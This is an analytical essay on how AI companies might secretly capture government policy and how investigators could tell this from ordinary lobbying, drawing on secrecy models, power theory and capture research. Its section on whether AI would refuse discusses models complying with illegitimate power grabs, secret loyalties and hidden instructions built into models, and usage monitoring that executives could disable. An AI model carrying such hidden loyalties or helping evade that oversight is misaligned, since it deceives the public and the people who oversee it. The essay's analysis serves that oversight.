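*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes built it to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings.

Suppose that N people know about a scheme and that each has a chance p of exposing it in any one year, deliberately or by accident. One person stays silent for the year with a chance of 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with a chance of (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one of them exposes the scheme that year is

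q = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Grimes treats q as the average number of exposures per year. The chance of exposure within t years is then

1 − exp(−t × q)

where exp is the exponential function.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years before Peter Buxtun exposed them. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI about six years after he began complaining about it. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. If 30,000 people knew about PRISM, p is about 1 in 245,000 per person per year. Tuskegee gives nearly the same figure, but the FBI case gives one about 60 times higher.

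The next table shows the chance of exposure within ten years at Grimes's lowest and highest estimates and at a thousand times his lowest.

| Each person's yearly chance of exposing the scheme | 20 people know | 2,000 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000409 (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.08% | 8% |
| 0.000245 (his highest estimate) | 5% | 98% |
| 0.00409 (a thousand times his lowest) | 54% | Nearly 100% |

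At the lowest of the three values of p, even 2,000 people would probably keep the secret for a decade, while at the highest, 20 people would be more likely than not to fail. The model supports the common-sense view that small groups keep secrets better than large ones, but we cannot use it to predict whether a particular small group would succeed unless we know p.

Grimes deliberately chose a low p, the yearly chance that any one conspirator exposes the secret, to show that a vast hoax would fail even if its members were unusually discreet. He counted the security agency's entire staff as conspirators, because spreading the same leak over more people gives a lower chance for each. Martin Robbins objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the true number for PRISM might have been hundreds or even tens. If it was 300, the same calculation makes p a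 hundred times higher. Grimes's low p was a cautious choice for his argument about vast hoaxes, but it makes a small scheme look safer from exposure than it is. Ross (2022) points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that it implies 100 people would have only about a 4% chance of exposure in a century.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes's estimate of p could be too high because it is based only on secrets that came out. The same problem affects what we know about past cases of capture. Grimes accepts that this may inflate his figure but thinks he more than offset it by using high estimates of how many people knew each secret.

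Hagen also discusses a criticism by the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Snowden came across the surveillance programme as a contractor, Buxtun learned of the syphilis study through his job, and Whitehurst reported misconduct he had taken no part in. The risk of exposure therefore depends on how many people could find out, which is harder to count than the number of conspirators. At an AI company, those people would include an engineer who accidentally opened a folder of training data that revealed the scheme.

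Robbins also found a mathematical error in Grimes's original equation. It gave wrong results when the number of conspirators changed over time, so the calculated chance that a secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died. Grimes fixed this five weeks after publication, in *Correction* (2016), and used the corrected equation in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The error does not affect the figures in the table, which assume a group of constant size.

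The model also treats each person's decision to talk as independent, although one confession may prompt others and a frightening leader may keep everyone quiet. A leak also does not always end a scheme. Hagen notes that the public may not believe it, and that many schemes need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. For example, a company that got a ten-year tax break might not care much if the story came out in year nine.

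Most importantly, Grimes's model covers only leaks by insiders. Outsiders can also expose a scheme, and replacing employees with AI does not make that less likely. Italian police found the P2 list while investigating something else, and users noticed Grok's hidden instruction about Musk and Trump. If, for illustration, journalists, rival companies and auditors together had a 5% chance each year of discovering a biased model, their chance of finding it within ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even if no insider ever talked.

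### How well AI companies keep secrets

AI companies leak often, though not always quickly. In August 2018, The Intercept revealed that Google was building a censored search engine for China, known as Dragonfly. The project had begun in the spring of 2017, and only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it. If 300 people kept it secret for 16 months, Grimes's method gives each person roughly a one in 400 chance of exposing it per year (p ≈ 0.0024), about 600 times his lowest estimate. At that rate, a group of 20 would have about a 38% chance of exposure within ten years.

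Like Grimes's figure, this one is weakened by coming from a secret that was exposed. But the case is closer to hidden capture than PRISM is, because the people involved were technology workers who could find other jobs and did not face prison for revealing classified information.

OpenAI kept a different secret for about as long. Early in 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. Executives told employees at a company meeting that April but did not tell the public, and The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. Hundreds of people may have kept quiet for more than a year, perhaps because few of them thought the company was doing anything wrong. Employees who believed their employer was corrupting a government might not keep quiet.

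OpenAI also gave departing employees a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and spoke publicly. After the report, OpenAI released former employees from the agreement.

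The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously and to stop punishing people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal.

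Legislators have since closed part of that gap. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on their most serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

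These laws are poorly suited to hidden capture. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that gives a ministry slightly slanted tax advice would not meet that threshold. Another California law protects workers who tell the government about any suspected crime or breach of regulations, but Forethought warns that building a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal. An engineer who discovered one might have to break a confidentiality agreement to reveal it, without knowing whether any law would protect them.

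Employees have kept talking despite these risks. In 2026 they told Axios about their fears over unreleased models, and somebody leaked Anthropic's draft bill. An executive planning to secretly capture government policy would have good reason to keep the plan from most of the staff.

### Would the AI refuse?

Replacing people with AI helps the schemers only if the AI cooperates. Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a public document under which Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the sentence that extends this rule to the company: "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Anthropic treats concealment as one sign that a use of power is illegitimate. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models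 to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life.

A model that reliably followed such rules would be harder to recruit than a person, because it has no finances or career to protect. But replacing many people with one model removes a safeguard, since a single objector among 200 engineers may be enough to stop a scheme. Thousands of copies of the same model are likely to make similar decisions, so if one copy complies with a request, most of the others probably will too. Grimes's formula assumes that each member decides independently, so it would not apply to such a workforce.

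Claude also might not report what it had seen. Under the January 2026 version of its constitution, Claude was to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, at least for the time being, because Anthropic did not yet trust its judgement. This is reasonable, since a model that misunderstood a lawful project could do serious harm by accusing people of crimes. Claude should therefore decline to help with a secret capture but should not alert a journalist or a prosecutor.

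A model may also fail to detect that it is helping with such a scheme. Forethought notes that some misuse shades into legal activities such as lobbying, and that the pattern may show only over many sessions. An executive could ask one copy of a model to find unclear wording in a tax bill, another to draft an amendment and a third to list legislators who might propose it. An honest lobbyist could make each of these requests. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies log how people use their models and review the logs for suspicious patterns, taking account of each user's job. This monitoring would work against a junior employee, but a chief executive might be able to switch it off.

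Training does not always produce the intended behaviour either. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and promises to be open about the differences. Davidson and colleagues report that employees of AI companies already use models with few safety guardrails. They expect that chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access to the strongest models, for example by arguing that it would make them more productive. The January 2026 constitution covered only Anthropic's main, generally available models, so a special internal version might not follow the same rules.

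The hardest problem is that the company writes the rules for its own AI. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi points out that Anthropic does not specify who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. He also thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because it will contain mistakes that Anthropic needs to fix. An article in Lawfare questions where a company gets the authority to call such a document a constitution, since constitutions are usually political.

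Governments can also push companies to change a model's rules. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon, but Google's agreement with the Pentagon could let officials remove a refusal that blocked them. Company leaders who wanted to capture a government would have the motive and the means to weaken the rules. Their main difficulty would be hiding this from the employees who train and test the model, which is one reason it matters how many of those employees remain.

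### Betrayal inside the group

Even if no employee exposes a scheme, its leaders can still betray each other. If leaders of two AI companies secretly worked together to capture a government, either could later reveal the scheme to hurt a competitor or escape punishment. Competition authorities exploit the same weakness in companies that secretly fix prices. The US Justice Department, for example, offers immunity to the first member of such a cartel that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

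Cartels are a useful comparison because they also depend on rivals trusting one another with a secret. In a 2006 review of studies, the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that known cartels lasted about five years on average, though some collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. These figures suggest that rivalry makes secret cooperation fragile but not impossible.

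Partners can hold a group together by keeping evidence against one another. Montesinos did this with his tapes until one leaked and exposed him. A company acting alone has no rival partners, but its leaders still have to trust each other.

AI might make that trust harder to maintain. Davidson and colleagues warn that, after a successful coup, a leader could replace even close allies with loyal AI systems. An ally who expected this would have a reason to betray the leader early, while there was still something to gain. The same could happen in a hidden capture, because a finance chief or friendly minister who is essential at the start may become unnecessary once AI can do their work. No court would enforce a leader's promise to share the rewards permanently.

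### Why those who stand to lose might not stop it

Most powerful people would lose influence if a smaller group gained control, and they have far more means to resist than ordinary citizens do. Forethought finds some hope in this because nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power, which gives even powerful leaders a reason to support safeguards now. If enough of them do, they can keep one another in check.

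In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave several reasons why this might still fail. One is that people may be so worried about a war, losing their jobs or whether AI systems deserve rights that they pay little attention to who controls AI. She compared this with the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Extinction would be bad for elites too, yet they disagree about the danger and many ignore it.

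She also expects outsiders to know very little about who has the best models, who has the most computing power and what deals powerful people are making in private. Even well-connected people may struggle to tell whether they are seeing ordinary collusion between business elites or something that could permanently take away their own power. She agrees that people would fight hard to stop the danger if it were obvious and nothing else seemed more urgent.

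The winners might also buy off potential opponents. If AI greatly raises the return on investments, anyone with substantial savings could become much richer and may not object to losing political influence. This could happen without secret payments for a whistleblower to reveal, because shareholders would gain automatically as the companies grew. But the more people share in the gains, the less the result resembles a scheme to benefit a small group.

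The last reason is speed. Hadshar fears that vast numbers of AI workers could get around checks that developed over centuries for people working at a human pace. She told Qureshi that she would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at its usual speed, which she does not find very plausible. AI research has sped up since then, but votes and court cases still take time.

Her point about visibility applies most directly to hidden capture. A rich rival who loses one clause in one bill may blame ordinary lobbying and move on, and so may the next rival. But a rival can fight back over its own losses without understanding the whole plan or persuading other elites to join in. It could sue over a lost contract or an unfair licence, and an American court could then order the company to hand over its internal records.

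## What evidence would distinguish hidden capture from ordinary lobbying?

Suppose a court obtained a company's internal records and lawyers found only ordinary lobbying in them. A doubter would take this as evidence against a secret scheme, but a believer could reply that the plotters kept the important things off paper, or that the company was a front for someone else. Political scientists argued about this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, and they never fully agreed on how to prove that a hidden group rules.

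### Dahl's test

In the 1950s two American sociologists claimed to have found ruling groups. Floyd Hunter wrote that a few business leaders controlled Atlanta. C. Wright Mills wrote that the heads of big corporations, the military and the federal government made the decisions that mattered to the whole country. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, answered them in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958).

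Dahl noticed that people can state a belief in hidden rulers in a way that makes it "virtually impossible to disprove". If a town's visible leaders turn out not to run it, a believer can say that a covert group does. If that group turns out not to run it either, the believer can propose another group behind it, and so on. Someone who thinks AI executives secretly control Congress could argue the same way. If the executives lost a vote, the believer could say that their investors were really in charge, or the intelligence services if the investors lost too. Such defeats can't disprove the theory because it no longer rules out any outcome.

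To prevent this, Dahl proposed a test with three conditions, which Lukes (2005), in *Power*, quotes in full. In short, they are:

1. The supposed ruling elite is a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of key political decisions on which the group wants something different from any other likely group.
3. In those cases, the group regularly gets its way.

Researchers have to name the group's members before looking at the results, or they could add whoever won. They also have to choose which decisions to study without knowing who won them, since anyone can find five laws that a company liked. The decisions must involve real disagreement, because when everybody wants the same law, researchers can't tell from its passage who has power. This problem made Gilens and Page's results hard to interpret.

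When the policy proposals a group opposes regularly fail, its record is suspicious only if it wins much more often than other opponents of similar proposals. If 70% of proposals fail anyway, a group that opposed 20 picked at random would expect about 14 to fail even if it had no influence.

Dahl used this approach in New Haven, Connecticut, and published the results in *Who Governs?* (1961). He traced decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations to see who had successfully proposed or blocked something. The most influential people were different in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

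On the public record of 2026, the AI elite would also fail Dahl's test for a ruling elite. Its members disagreed about regulation, funded opposing candidates and lost several important fights. They were on both sides of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But Dahl designed his test for people who rule a whole community, and hidden capture may be much narrower. FirstEnergy secretly paid for one Ohio law, but it did not regularly prevail over every other group in the state. Dahl's test would also miss a company that bought a single clause.

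### Issues that never reach a vote

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, agreed with much of the criticism of Hunter and Mills, but thought Dahl's side had also chosen methods that settled the answer in advance. A researcher who studies only decisions will miss the power to stop an issue from coming up for decision. In their view, anyone who creates or strengthens barriers to airing a conflict in public has power, even if they do it unconsciously.

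For example, an AI company might persuade a committee chair never to schedule a hearing on a data-centre tax, so there would be no vote for Dahl to include in his sample. In Hadshar's Apex story, the president's proposal disappears in much the same way, after advice from biased models.

But countless ideas never reach a vote, most of them because too few people care. A researcher who can count any missing law as evidence of secret power has the kind of theory Dahl complained about. According to Lukes, Bachrach and Baratz came to accept that a researcher must be able to observe a conflict, whether open or covert, and must otherwise assume that people really do agree. That makes the idea testable, though testing it takes some effort. An investigator can look for a withdrawn bill, a cancelled hearing, or a petition that officials refused to consider.

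Lukes thought they had conceded too much. He asked why power could not also work by securing people's consent, so that no conflict ever arises. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes his term for the result, "latent conflict", meaning a clash between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of people who may not be conscious of them. In the Apex story, for example, AI advisers convince citizens that the merger is a fine idea, so the citizens have no complaint for a researcher to find.

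This idea covers the most worrying kind of AI influence, but it is very hard to test because a researcher has to know what people would have wanted without that influence. Lukes discusses the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons why people put up with arrangements that seem to hurt them. They may be resisting in ways outsiders don't see, they may get something in return, they may find resistance too risky or difficult, or they may be unaware of their true interests. Outsiders may not be able to tell these cases apart, because they see no open resistance in any of them.

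Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, gives an example of how easily judgments about people's interests can go wrong. Lukes had argued that badly polluted air harmed the interests of steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with it. But he assumed they could have had cleaner air without losing their jobs, and Baldwin objects that this is the point in dispute. By 2005 Lukes accepted that people have several interests, which can conflict.

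Baldwin also thinks the critics were unfair to Dahl. *Who Governs?* used six measures of influence, and Bachrach and Baratz criticized only one of them. Dahl had written about control of the agenda as early as 1953, and he once worked out how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. Baldwin thinks the two sides disagreed mostly about how to measure power, not how to define it.

AI makes one part of Lukes's idea easier to test than it was when he published it in 1974. Researchers cannot control whether a town has a ruling elite, but they can give a biased chatbot to half of a group and an ordinary one to the other half, as Velez and colleagues did in their eight-week experiment. If the two halves end up with different opinions, the chatbot is the likely cause, and researchers don't have to decide what the participants' real interests are. The method works only if researchers have access to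 the model that people actually use.

### Domhoff's other methods

Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science*, makes a more practical objection to Dahl's test. He argues that researchers can seldom tell who really won a decision without historical archives or the testimony of participants and whistleblowers. Politicians claim credit for things they did not do and are deliberately vague about the rest. He therefore adds reputation to his indicators of power, alongside who benefits, who holds office and who wins. Researchers measure reputation by asking well-informed people who they think is powerful.

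Domhoff used interviews and archives to re-examine Dahl's study of decisions in New Haven. Dahl shared his original interviews with him in 1975, and the papers of the city's mayor and the mayor's chief aide became available in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Domhoff concluded from these sources that Yale had played a much larger part in getting federal urban renewal money for the city than earlier research had shown. If he is right, even a careful study by a professor who worked at Yale missed something important that took about 40 years to come out.

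Dahl's supporters objected to treating wealth, official posts and reputation as extra signs of power. A group may be rich by accident, business leaders in official posts may be figureheads, and informants asked who has power may just repeat what they read in the newspapers. Domhoff answers that every method has weaknesses, Dahl's perhaps most of all. In *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, he cites a study of Dallas that examined reputations, official positions and decisions and reached the same conclusion from each.

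Two of his signs, wealth and reputation, are of little use for AI. The owners of successful AI companies are rich because customers and investors pay for what they make, so their wealth is almost no evidence that they have captured a government. They would also do well in any survey of reputations, since many of them tell the public that their technology will change the world. Archives and whistleblowers would be much more useful, but archives tend to open decades too late.

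### What proof of capture demands

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss asked a narrower question than Dahl's, namely when a regulated industry has captured its regulator, and found that people usually make this accusation with very little proof. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of a book they edited, quotes their definition of capture as regulation being consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

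Anyone alleging capture has to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended and caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets this standard without controversy. They thought the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, which regulated American airlines, came closest.

The public interest is the hardest part, because supporters of almost any policy can say it serves the public. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the laws Congress has passed as a benchmark. If Congress told an agency to reduce pollution and the agency keeps helping polluters, it has departed from the public interest as Congress defined it. This benchmark works for agencies, but not when someone has captured the legislature. House Bill 6 was the law, so Ohio's regulators could have followed it and still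 served FirstEnergy. For a suspicious statute, investigators would need another benchmark, such as the purpose its sponsors publicly announced.

To show that a group has changed policy, an accuser has to say what the policy would otherwise have been, which Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture*, calls a difficult counterfactual inquiry. Even proof of bribery may not show that the bribes changed policy. The Minerals Management Service oversaw American offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and some of its officials had taken bribes and excessive gifts from the industry. But Christopher Carrigan, whose study Wallach describes, found a broad public consensus behind the agency's decision to put energy production first, so the agency might have opened the same areas to drilling without the bribes and gifts.

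The industry's role can also be less clear than it looks. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Scholars long treated this as a classic example of capture, but Moss and Jonathan Decker found in the records that radio engineers, manufacturers and amateurs had all opposed the expansion. The broadcasters were divided, and some had been the expansion's strongest supporters.

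A law that benefits a company doesn't by itself prove hidden capture. Suppose Congress passes a tax credit worth $400 million to one data-centre company. Legislators may have wanted the jobs, voters may have elected a party that promised to support the industry, or the company may have had a good argument. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, points out that many studies show only that policy matches what an industry wanted, which is equally consistent with ordinary representation or with an overlap between the industry's interests and the public's.

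A company may have sought a law for its own benefit even if the law burdens it. Philip Morris lobbied hard in the 2000s for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco. Wallach suggests it wanted rules that would make it harder for new companies to compete. David Sacks made a similar accusation about Amodei's plan for AI.

Hidden capture involves concealment, which is easier to prove than harm to the public interest. Whether a company secretly funded the sponsor of a subsidy, or trained a model to recommend it, is a question of fact, while reasonable people can disagree about whether the subsidy is good policy. It makes sense for investigators to look for the hidden act first and argue about the public interest afterwards.

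Engstrom finds little solid evidence in the research that organised industries systematically defeat the public, and notes that they often lose. But he suspects that scholars may have been looking in the wrong place. Major new regulations attract public comment and congressional attention, while individual decisions about whom to prosecute or exempt often attract neither. For example, the Justice Department regularly decides whether to join lawsuits that private citizens bring against people who defraud the government. Until Engstrom built a large database of these cases, even Congress had no overview of what the department was doing. In AI policy, the equivalents would include export licences, procurement contracts and decisions not to investigate.

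### What happens when a connection breaks

Economists can estimate what political connections are worth without seeing any secret payments. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman (2001) studied Indonesia under President Suharto, who ruled for three decades until 1998. He looked at how share prices changed when investors suddenly had reason to think Suharto might leave power. Comparing the profits of connected and unconnected firms would not have isolated the value of the connections, because connected firms may spend their extra profits on maintaining those connections, and good managers may also be good at making political friends.

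A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated the 25 largest Indonesian business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. The groups belonging to Suharto's children scored 5. Fisman applied the ratings to 79 companies on the stock exchange and found six occasions between 1995 and 1997 when rumours spread that Suharto was ill. On all six, shares in the more dependent companies did worse than shares in the less dependent ones.

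The gap was wider for more serious rumours. Fisman judged a rumour's seriousness by how far the whole market fell, after adjusting for movements elsewhere in Asia. For each extra 1% the market fell, a company lost about 0.28 percentage points more than a company one step below it on the scale.

None of the rumours was the same as Suharto's actual death. Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would fall if he died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20%. His equation then gives

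extra loss per step = 0.19 + (0.28 × 20) ≈ 5.8 percentage points

The 0.19 is the part of the gap that does not depend on how far the market falls. The scale has four steps from bottom to top, so the best-connected companies would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least connected. Fisman warned that this estimate went far beyond the events in his data. *Does Democratization Promote Competition*, a World Bank working paper, found that companies connected to Suharto lost substantial market share after he resigned, which supports the general picture.

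The method can also produce a negative result, which makes it more useful. In *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney*, Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012) tested how shares in companies with personal ties to Dick Cheney responded to news of his heart attacks, to his surprise selection as George W. Bush's running mate, and to changes in the odds of a Bush victory and of war in Iraq. They estimated the value of the ties as zero in every case, and concluded that American institutions were effective at preventing that sort of favouritism.

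Other results are harder to interpret. Faccio and Parsley studied sudden deaths of politicians around the world and found that companies based in a dead politician's home town lost about 2% of their value. Brown and Huang found in *All the President's Friends* that American companies' shares tended to do unusually well when their executives met senior officials at the White House between 2009 and 2015. Investors evidently valued political access, but that access could have been lawful. Milyo (2012) notes in *Stock Market Reactions to Political Events* that some firms' value depends strongly on which party is in power. A coal company's shares may fall when a friendly president loses because investors expect tighter pollution rules, even if the company and the president never exchanged favours.

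The bigger problem with using share prices to detect hidden capture is that investors can react only to connections they know about. Investors in Jakarta knew who Suharto's children were. If only five people knew that an AI company had a secret arrangement with a minister, the minister's sudden death would probably not move its shares. The effect could also be too small to detect. A clause worth $1 billion to a $2 trillion company is 0.05% of the company's value, and its shares move by more than that on most days.

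### Signs to look for

Carpenter wrote in ProMarket that society had never agreed on the warning signs of regulatory capture. The table lists some possible signs of hidden capture, with what we would expect to see in each case.

| What to examine | Ordinary lobbying | Hidden capture |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company reports its lobbying and states its position openly | Money passes through groups that hide their donors, or the company conceals what it did to a product officials use |
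| Drafting history | Officials can say who proposed the wording and when | Nobody will say where the wording came from, or the supposed author did not write it |
| Breadth of beneficiaries | Often a whole industry or a large class of firms | Often one firm or a few people, behind general wording |
| Organised opposition | The company wins some fights, loses others and often has to compromise | The company wins far more often than similar firms do, or opponents drop out without a good reason |
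| Auditors and journalists | The company argues with them but gives them some access | The company blocks checks that others accept, or punishes people who talk |
| Reversals | Officials explain a change of position with reasons that others can check | Officials change position suddenly and give no reason, or a false one |
| Share prices when a connection breaks | Little change beyond what the expected change in policy would explain | An extra fall in the connected company's shares, if investors know about the connection |

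Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A company may keep auditors away from its models because it fears theft, and an official may refuse to explain a decision because it involves classified information. Many of the clauses written for one company in the 1986 tax act were probably fair. A group hiding its control over policy could also imitate ordinary lobbying by filing every report on time and losing a few fights on purpose.

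A company can lobby openly and run a hidden scheme at the same time. In Ohio, supporters of House Bill 6 argued for it in public while the payments to Householder's group stayed secret. Extensive ordinary lobbying therefore does not rule out a hidden scheme.

### How much should a sign change our minds?

When a possible sign of hidden capture appears, the probability of capture depends on how much more often that sign appears in cases of hidden capture than in innocent ones, and on how common hidden capture is overall. An invented example shows how these two factors combine.

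Suppose that 10 of 1,000 laws that helped AI companies resulted from hidden capture, and that investigators look for clauses that benefit only one firm. They would find such a clause in 90% of the captured laws and 20% of the others, so it is 4.5 times as likely under capture. That gives 9 captured laws with the clause and 198 others. If nothing else is known about a law with such a clause, the chance that it was captured is 9 in 207, or about 4%. That is more than four times the original 1%, but about 96% of accusations based on the clause alone would be wrong.

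Then suppose that someone finds an internal document describing a secret plan to get the clause passed. Such a document would turn up for 10% of captured laws and only 0.2% of innocent ones, perhaps because an employee had written up a plan that nobody carried out. It is therefore 50 times likelier under capture. We can combine the two pieces of evidence by using odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

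(1 ÷ 99) × 4.5 × 50 ≈ 2.27

Odds of 2.27 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 69%. The document would justify a serious investigation, but 69% is well short of what a criminal court would require.

Nobody knows the true starting figure, and it makes a large difference.

| Starting probability of capture | After the suspicious clause | After the document as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 18% |
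| 1% | 4% | 69% |
| 10% | 33% | 96% |

Two people could therefore look at the same clause and the same document, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether capture was likely.

Multiplying the numbers is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent among captured laws and also among innocent ones. This means that, within each group, investigators must be no more likely to find a document for a law with a suspicious clause than for one without. If they search for documents only after seeing a suspicious clause, that condition fails, and they would have to recalculate the figures for laws with such a clause.

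Treating related signs of capture as independent can produce overconfidence. Three independent signs, each 4.5 times as likely under capture as under ordinary lobbying, would raise a 1% chance of capture to about 48%. If the signs are a clause that benefits one company, a newspaper article about that clause and a senator's complaint based on the article, they count as one sign and should raise the chance only to about 4%. Conspiracy theories often grow because people count the same fact again each time somebody repeats it.

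The possibility of forgery would also weaken the document as evidence. If pranksters or rivals produced a convincing fake for 1% of all laws, a document like this would be only about nine times as likely to appear with capture as without it, and the final probability of capture would drop from 69% to about 29%. AI has made fakes easier to produce, so investigators would need to establish where a document came from before relying on it.

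Failing to find a document is much weaker evidence than finding one. In the example, 90% of captured laws never produce a document, so a fruitless search would lower the probability of capture only from about 4.3% to 3.9%. A negative result is stronger evidence when the test usually detects capture. Suppose the suspected method was a biased AI adviser, and a matched-control test would detect the bias 80% of the time and wrongly flag a fair model 5% of the time. A negative result would then lower the probability from about 4.3% to about 1%.

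The same arithmetic shows what is wrong with the endless series of hidden groups that Dahl described. If a believer says that hidden rulers would produce a clean test just as often as an innocent company would, then neither a clean test nor a failed one can be evidence for or against the theory.

### California's veto of an AI safety bill

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a written safety plan, a way to shut their models down and yearly outside audits, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Both houses of the legislature had passed it by large margins, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The veto is a reasonable case for testing the signs of hidden capture because one person's decision gave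 several of the most powerful AI companies what they wanted.

Much of what was disclosed looks like ordinary lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic both sent public letters about the bill, and California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report which bills they worked on and how much they paid. The drafting history is also fairly open. Anthropic asked for particular changes, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, adopted some of them and said so. But the public cannot see everything that companies and donors told the governor in private, or who helped write his veto message.

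The veto had no single obvious beneficiary, because it spared every developer of very large models and pleased smaller firms that feared losing access to free models. The AI elite wasn't united behind the veto either. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his own company.

The companies that opposed the bill lost in the legislature before they won with the governor. They also had allies who did not work for them, including Nancy Pelosi, former speaker of the US House, and some well-known AI researchers, though other equally well-known researchers supported the bill. This mixed record fits ordinary lobbying better than steady control. But Dahl would not have drawn a conclusion from one decision, and a group that controlled only the governor would not have needed to win in the legislature.

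Critics could speak freely, as far as the public record shows. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly criticised the company's opposition to the bill, and newspapers covered the fight closely.

Newsom's veto followed concerns he had voiced earlier that month about the bill's effect on the industry. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which also concentrates on the largest models. That could seem suspicious, but one innocent explanation is that the newer law requires much less of developers. It mainly makes them publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it followed a report from experts whom Newsom had asked for advice.

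Share prices cannot help much here. Fisman's method depends on events that surprise investors, and investors have known for years when Newsom's term will end. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in 2024, while Alphabet and Meta were so large that their daily price movements would have hidden the value of avoiding one state law.

The signs fit open lobbying much better than hidden capture. It is harder to say whether the veto was regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The companies intended to stop the bill and acted on that intent, but people who study AI still disagree about whether the bill would have served the public. Nobody can be sure that Newsom would have signed it if the companies had stayed silent. There is no public evidence that anyone secretly promised him anything, but an authentic message containing such a promise would outweigh almost everything else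 in the record.

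## How does hidden capture compare with coups, backsliding and open oligarchy?

Hidden capture is one of several ways a small group can take control of a state. Soldiers can seize it, an elected leader can dismantle the checks on their own power, and rich people can rule it openly. Citizens might also lose their influence over government without anyone planning it.

| Danger | Who acts | Whose cooperation they need | Can the public see it? | How it ends |
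|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden capture | Company leaders, owners or officials, in secret | Officials and legislators, who may not know the purpose | Not while it works | In known cases, exposure, then trials, resignations or repeal |
| Military coup | Mostly army officers | Enough soldiers to take the capital, while the rest stay out | Yes, usually within hours | Another coup, an election or a handover to civilians |
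| Democratic backsliding | An elected leader and the ruling party | Legislators, judges, civil servants and enough voters | Yes, though each step may look minor | Election defeat, or a stable autocracy |
| Open rule by the rich | Owners of land or large businesses | Politicians, and a public that accepts it or cannot stop it | Yes | Wider voting rights, revolution or conquest |
| Gradual loss of influence | Nobody in particular | Millions of people making ordinary choices | Partly, in economic statistics | It has not happened yet |

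These dangers overlap. Peru had a coup, backsliding and hidden capture within a decade. Fujimori closed Congress with the army's support, weakened the courts while winning elections, and let his intelligence chief, Montesinos, bribe people who could still oppose the government.

### Coups

Powell and Thyne compiled one of the standard lists of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They still update the list, and added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Because the attempt must be overt, their list excludes hidden capture.

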